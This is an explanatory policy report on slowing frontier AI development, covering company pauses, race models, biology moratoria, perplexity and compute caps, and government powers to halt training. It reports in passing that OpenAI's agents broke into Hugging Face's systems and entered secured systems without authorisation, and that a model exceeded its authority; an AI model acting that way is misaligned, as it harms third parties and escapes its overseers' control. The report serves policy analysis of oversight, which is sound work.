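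In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a chief executive. The Anthropic dissenters, who wanted to slow a company down, had less power, partly because those who had resigned could no longer refuse to do the work. A resignation can still draw attention to a problem, as Rotblat's might have if he had been free to explain it. But a company that relies on resignations loses the people most likely to object next time. A protected right to stop a run would let them object and keep their jobs.

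### Were the pauses real restraint?

The companies gave up something they value by pausing. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so Amodei is reasonable to call six weeks "very substantial". Anthropic took staff from the teams that build its models, which suggests it did more than change its schedule. It says it acted without waiting for an incident, and it had no written duty to stop after dropping its pause pledge in February. OpenAI held back its largest planned run and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

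A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would hardly have set the company back. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The staff transfers also make a trick less likely, but they don't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

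Even a genuine six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If all of Anthropic's work now went twice as fast, as METR estimated for well-specified tasks, the company could stop completely for six weeks a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. In fact, only pretraining stopped, and smaller-scale research continued.

The stronger objection is that each company judged its own restart. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairing one fault, and its agents attacked Hugging Face four days later. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and paused training again less than a month later. The second restart was not necessarily a mistake, because the September incident was much less serious and better monitoring may have helped staff catch it. But OpenAI's own confidence was a poor guide in July, and it was again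 the published condition for resuming in September.

Anthropic has the same problem in January. It has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it has not published the standard it will use to judge that progress. If it published one before the deadline, and someone outside the pretraining team had the power to refuse the restart, outsiders could tell whether the model had met the standard or the company had restarted because it no longer wanted to wait.

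## Slowing down when rivals do not

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic was putting off training its next model. A company that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up, and if the rivals are less careful, the delay may make nobody safer. Two mathematical models describe how competition and honest mistakes can defeat caution. In biology, scientists and funders have each stopped a line of research in many laboratories at once.

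### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

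A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's abilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can choose 0.29 and win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the other team would gain less from winning recklessly, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win.

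Solving the model with μ and e both set to 1 gives these average risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Having more teams raises the risk because the winner has a smaller lead to give up for safety. Risk also rises when teams learn their own abilities, because a team that finds it is weak can stay in the race only by cutting its precautions. If the teams also learn each other's abilities, the average risk in this extreme case stays the same.

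Other settings give milder results. If abilities vary twice as widely (μ = 2), two teams that know nothing take every precaution and the risk is zero. If teams care little about who wins, adding teams can lower the risk, because the most able team in a larger group has more ability to spare.

The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams can't make binding agreements. The first two assumptions fit AI companies only loosely. Several companies sell AI models of similar ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product. Most 2026 proposals for slowing down try to change the third by letting companies make promises that others can check.

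### When one mistake is enough

Even companies that don't care about winning can go ahead too often. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to train a model that is in fact too dangerous. Each studies the evidence honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With twenty companies it would be 88%.

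This result assumes that any one company can act alone, that the others can't undo the harm, and that the companies make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10%. Real companies are somewhere between these two cases, since they read the same research and sometimes hire the same contractors, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Irregular.

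Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a vote. If the five companies voted and obeyed the majority, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to 0.9%. But a company that expects to profit from going ahead has a reason to ignore the vote, so deferring to the group works best when the companies are not racing each other.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a project rather than start one. If five reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a safe training run, the run will be blocked 41% of the time. OpenAI's September proposal would carry this risk because it would let any of several senior managers veto a run. That is reasonable if a needless delay does much less harm than an accident.

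### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Others would have put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so the scientists feared that an altered strain might spread.

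In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

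Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants. The letter's signatories were giving up experiments of their own, which made the request more credible. They also asked for only a narrow halt and proposed a meeting to reconsider it.

In 1974, few laboratories worked with recombinant DNA, and nobody was yet making much money from it. By 1977, a commercial race to produce insulin was under way, and a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. AI companies are also few, but they already have investors and customers waiting.

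### The gain-of-function funding pause

The US government stopped new federal funding in October 2014 for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research. Several accidents had come to light that summer. Government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a deadly strain of bird flu, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

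The halt initially covered 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The halt held for three years because the government controlled the money. But the government could only ask foreign and privately funded laboratories to join.

In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing such projects case by case. The reviewers soon approved two bird flu projects without announcing the approvals, which the public learned about from the journal *Science* in 2019. The restart depended on a new review procedure, not on evidence that the experiments had become safer.

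### How fast Anthropic is moving

A plan to slow AI development needs some measure of its speed. After an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure for well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

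METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI but called this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

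The estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, or because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may also soon be out of date. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the review.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His reply is plausible, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement.

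Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes them. A rule based only on released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

Anthropic's own warning system may also have been late. The company has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

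### From an appeal to a waiting period

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Each company can interpret for itself what "enough for safety to keep up" means, so any release schedule might count as slow. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Anthropic told investors that the call did not describe its own development or release timelines.

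Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do the checking. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit them, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up out of control.

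The comparison is a good one, because a fixed wait has little effect on slow development but a large effect on fast development. This table gives the number of new generations per year if each model has to help build the next and no work on a successor starts during the wait:

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
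| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 4.0 |

People and older models would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller in practice, but it could still matter at the current pace. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until October, by which time the company had finished the second model and perhaps the third.

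The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time. For now, the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. It could classify a useful model as a minor update, or call an experiment safety research even if it also makes models more capable. It could also use a model before training ends and the wait begins.

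Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can see whether Anthropic is keeping the rule. It recalls that in June the company pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, so one rival's refusal would have released it from the pledge. The 14-day wait has no such condition, so Anthropic has at least stopped using its rivals as a reason not to start slowing down. An evaluator with access to the company's work logs could check most of its compliance with the rule.

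### Limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI. One of the measurements would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a passage of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

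where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on. A lower value means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Pachocki published loss values for OpenAI's models, measured after pretraining. He wrote that groundbreaking mathematical results began to appear once the company moved to a model at about 0.76. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model and said this was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 44% at 0.819, 47% at 0.76 and 51% at 0.68.

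Those differences look small compared with the changes Pachocki describes, and nobody has shown that they caused the changes. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the first stage. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's value would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

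The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's log-probabilities add up to −100. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.77. If the other uses 150, its log-perplexity is 0.67, and it appears to have passed through Pachocki's window. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would be easy. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring per byte of text, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on how a model splits words.

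A company could also make a model's score worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones, and Pachocki did not name an auditor.

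Larsen and his co-authors worry more about research that continues under the limit. A company could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. If the limit were then relaxed, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities might jump. The three still support the proposal because it would provide more time and set a standard that others could improve. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on training methods.

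Pachocki gave no first limit and no date, Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. In a later post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the first threshold should prioritize the ability to monitor models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Without a stated milestone for crossing a limit, companies would wait until they felt confident, as OpenAI was doing in September.

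Publishing the values also showed OpenAI's competitors more clearly where it stood, a drawback that Pachocki acknowledged. In the race model, such knowledge can make teams less careful. But the model doesn't account for agreements, and companies can't agree on a common limit if nobody knows how close each of them is to it.

### A cap on research compute

Another proposal limits the resources that go into AI research instead of the models that come out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) that each company record every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It would then classify the jobs and publish the share of its compute used to make models more capable. An independent auditor would verify the figures.

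In the proposal's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under a 15% cap on capability research, it would have to shift most of that compute to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think this would be enough, and want people to use the year to build a more lasting system.

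A company has a commercial reason to accept this kind of cap, since it can sell the compute it no longer uses for research. The cap also covers both early and late training. But a cut from 64% to 15% leaves a company with a bit less than a quarter of its research compute, so its researchers could undo the cut by learning to use compute about four times as efficiently. This is a serious concern because METR found that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up.

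A company could evade the cap by hiding chips, renting them through another firm, labeling capability research as safety work, or training new models on answers produced for customers. The auditor would therefore need access to the company's records and a way to compare them with the number of chips it owns or rents. Larsen and Dean admit that it's hard to draw a sharp line between capability research and other work, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

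Larsen and Dean argue that almost every other plan needs a similar audit, because a company could obey a rule on the compute it reports and break it on the rest. That is a good reason to start with the records even if nobody can yet agree on a cap.

### A standards body without a regulator

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for common standards on testing models before release and reporting safety incidents. The body would also certify outside auditors, who could check a company's tests and reports.

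The AI companies modelled the plan on FINRA, a US regulator funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now plan to go ahead without federal oversight and have not said what enforcement powers their body would have.

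A company could avoid such a body's rules by not joining or by leaving after an unwelcome decision. The body's standards might also cover release but not training or internal use, where the serious accidents of 2026 happened. The body could still make test results comparable and set common qualifications for auditors.

### Objections in Washington and the industry

The Indian Express reported that President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Voluntary limits fit that position better than Amodei's proposed law, but they depend on every leading company taking part.

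BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" in November along with Canada and five other countries. They promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems when things went wrong. Meta, Google and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

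Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has written at length about controlling AI but ignored the problem of controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also thinks rules for frontier companies would let incumbents, who can afford many lawyers, keep out newcomers. This risk is a good reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models and to keep the companies from writing them alone. It's a weaker reason to have no rules, because training a frontier model already costs more than most newcomers can raise.

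### China and the length of the lead

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a partial slowdown could erase a lead that small. If US companies progressed at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, a 6-month lead would disappear after one year and a 12-month lead after two.

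The US lead over China, as Amodei estimates it, leaves room for a delay of several weeks, but not for repeating that delay indefinitely. Amodei replies that the United States can also slow China down, and he supports bills on the export and security of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei says, because a country that catches up by copying may progress more slowly once it has to advance on its own.

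Theft could suddenly shorten the lead. If a slowed company keeps inventing better methods but doesn't use them, a rival that steals and uses them could move ahead. Anthropic's decision to spend part of its delay on securing its models therefore addresses competition from China as well as the risk of accidents. An agreement that included Chinese companies would be better still, but each side would need a way to check the other's compute or models, which neither the waiting period nor the planned standards body provides.

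### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three AI companies agreed to delay better models, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit competition, whatever their motives. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument, ruling that a belief that competition is dangerous does not excuse companies from competing.

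Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait avoid this problem, because a company is allowed to slow itself down without an agreement with its rivals. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law. Shared testing methods are easier to defend than a shared date or limit, because they don't have to restrict what anyone builds.

The lack of government oversight could expose the planned standards body to antitrust challenges. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix commission rates, which antitrust law would normally forbid, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Without a similar supervisor, the AI companies may have to limit their body to testing and reporting. If Congress required the same waiting period of every company, they would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with one another.

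## What governments can order

A law that slowed every company equally would avoid the antitrust problem, but few existing laws do this. As of December 2026, no US law written for AI lets an official stop a training run, however dangerous it looks. The European Union can order a model off the market and China can block a model's public release, but both have much less power over work inside a company, where the accidents of 2026 began.

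### Four kinds of power

Governments control dangerous technology with four main instruments, which differ in who has to prove what:

- Disclosure duties make a company publish or report how it manages risk. The company can go ahead whatever the report contains, provided it is honest.
- Audits bring in an outsider to check the company's claims. A bad audit stops nothing unless a law attaches a consequence to it.
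- Licensing makes the company get permission first. The company has to show that the activity is safe enough, so if the evidence is unclear, the activity doesn't start.
- Emergency halts let an official stop something already under way. The official usually has to show that there is a danger, so if the evidence is unclear, the activity continues.

The power to order an emergency halt is of little use to a government without reports from the company or inspectors inside it. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI itself didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, so no official could have known to order a halt.

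### Who can stop what

| Law or arrangement | Training run | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | No express power | Mostly outside the Act | European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China's generative AI rules | No express power | Outside the rules | Regulators can withhold registration or suspend a service |
| UK | Company only | Company only | Company only |
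| US export controls | No general power | Commerce Department can bar foreign staff | Commerce Department can bar foreign users |
| White House Accord | Company only | Company only | Company only |
| California SB 53 | Company only; state can seek fines | Company only; state can seek fines | Company only; state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company only | Company only | Company only; state can seek fines |
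| Illinois SB 315 | Company only | Company only | Company only |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Companies must test these models, protect them from theft and reduce the risks they pose. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 it can then "request" that a company reduce a systemic risk or take the model off the market. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

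A company doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission has to build a case against the model. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes most purely internal use. The Commission would therefore have had little power over the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If a company keeps training a model that is already on the market, a demand to reduce systemic risk might affect that training, though Article 93 doesn't mention training.

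China comes closer to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can later suspend the service. The assessment mostly concerns prohibited content, and the rules exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. The Chinese government has many informal ways to stop a company, but these rules don't give it a procedure for judging whether a training run is dangerous.

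Britain has no comparable statute. AISI tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. It can tell a company or a minister that a model is dangerous, but it can't order anyone to stop.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on a model when they release it, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. A company that promises in its framework to stop training at some threshold therefore breaks the law if it doesn't stop.

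But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the invented example, the six-week delay costs $2 billion, 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. Companies can also promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and concludes that a company may submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, along with the California and New York laws,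 as transparency legislation.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with outside checks on AI companies, but neither, as introduced, would give an auditor the power to halt anything. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. That defence could weaken the pressure from lawsuits if the certifying bodies were lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and stay independent of the companies they audit.

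### A voluntary accord and a compulsory letter

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure any problems get fixed.

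The accord covers training as well as deployment. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording describes the summer's accidents more directly than most of the laws do. But the accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write the steps into law as the technology develops.

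The federal government had already used a much stronger power, export-control law, in June. This law can treat giving a foreigner access to sensitive technology as an export, even inside the United States. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive.

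The directive ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so it restricted internal use as well as release. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

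An American official could in practice use export law to force a company to withdraw a model within hours, without any AI statute. But export law governs who gets access to a technology, so it is poorly suited to training accidents. An American engineer can run a dangerous experiment without exporting anything.

### What reactors and aircraft have to prove

Under the traditional route in the United States, a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor, and an operating licence before it runs one. A newer route combines the two, but the commission must still confirm that the finished plant meets its criteria before the company loads fuel. The company submits an analysis of the site, the design and how the plant would behave in a series of accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. The commission must find "reasonable assurance"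 that the plant will not endanger the public. The company carries the burden of proof, so missing data count against it.

Under the same system, an AI company would need permission before a large training run and again before using the finished model internally. No jurisdiction in the table requires permission at either stage.

Aircraft makers must also prove to the FAA that a new design meets the agency's standards, and they need a special certificate even to fly a prototype. For airliners, FAA guidance sets a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure, and no single fault may cause one. Test flights alone could not show that a design meets this limit. By the rule of 3/n, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead combine flight tests with what they know about parts such as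 pumps and sensors, whose failure rates they can measure separately.

The FAA can also ground an aircraft. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, once it had evidence linking the two accidents. Boeing then had to show that its repairs worked, which took 20 months. Once a regulator has found a reason to order a halt, the burden of proof can therefore shift to the company, which needs evidence to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, judged their own restarts in 2026.

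Engineers cannot calculate a frontier model's failure rate by combining the failure rates of its parts, so a company could not honestly claim to meet a standard like the FAA's. This is a serious obstacle to licensing models, but a smaller one to licensing the facilities where companies test them. Engineers know how to inspect a network for a shared login or an open internet connection, both of which contributed to accidents in 2026. A licence for a test facility could also cover many models, much as approval for a secure biology laboratory covers many experiments, but it would not show that a model was safe to release.

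### Amodei's case for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for compulsory limits, though he thought it had been right to begin with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He now thought there was enough evidence to justify limits. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software flaws, and he expected biological risks and loss of control to follow.

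He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington at the time.

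In November Amodei extended the proposal to include work inside the company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that risk assessments would cover training and internal use, and that the government could block training as well as deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Amodei also wanted embedded evaluators and a compulsory waiting period.

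The June essay leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one passage Amodei writes that a release should be blocked if the model does "not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the company, as in aircraft certification. In his list of measures, the government can block a model if someone determines that it presents unacceptable risks, which puts the burden on the government. When tests are inconclusive, the first rule blocks the release and the second allows it. Tests are often inconclusive, as Apollo Research's were after three days with GPT-6 Astra.

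Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a decision to block a new training run would have to rely on the previous model or on a forecast. Stopping a run at a checkpoint would be easier, because evaluators can test the partly trained model.

### Bills before Congress

The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills that would let an official stop AI development, though none had become law. Amodei's November proposal is included here for comparison:

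| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or deployment | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Advanced development and superintelligence | No permission, or a banned capability |
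| Amodei's November outline | Government | Training or deployment | Capabilities ahead of safeguards |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It combines disclosure, audits and an emergency halt. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The attack on Hugging Face supports this criticism, because many tests shared a software service, which would have given an inspector reason to demand repairs, but few officials would have called it an imminent catastrophe.

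The Kill Switch Act would also make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Summaries of the bill differ on when officials could act. Crowell & Moring write that they could act when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean waiting until the harm had occurred. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* instead describes systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm.

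Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a system closer to reactor licensing. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would then need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. METR thinks Anthropic's models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents entered secured systems without authorisation in July. The ban could therefore cover some systems that companies already have, or only future ones, depending on how the criteria combine.

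Trump can veto any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Agreement is most likely on narrower measures. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

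A federal law could also limit what states can require. Trahan's office said the House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Can a regulator know enough?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He says Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own safety policy, because with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can go to things that hardly matter while a major danger isn't on the list. A legislature may take years to make the kind of revision that a company can make to its own policy in weeks.

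Most of the necessary tools also don't exist yet. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules depends on methods of measurement, thresholds and institutions to assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the proposal, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that OpenAI specified these much less fully than the override of state law.

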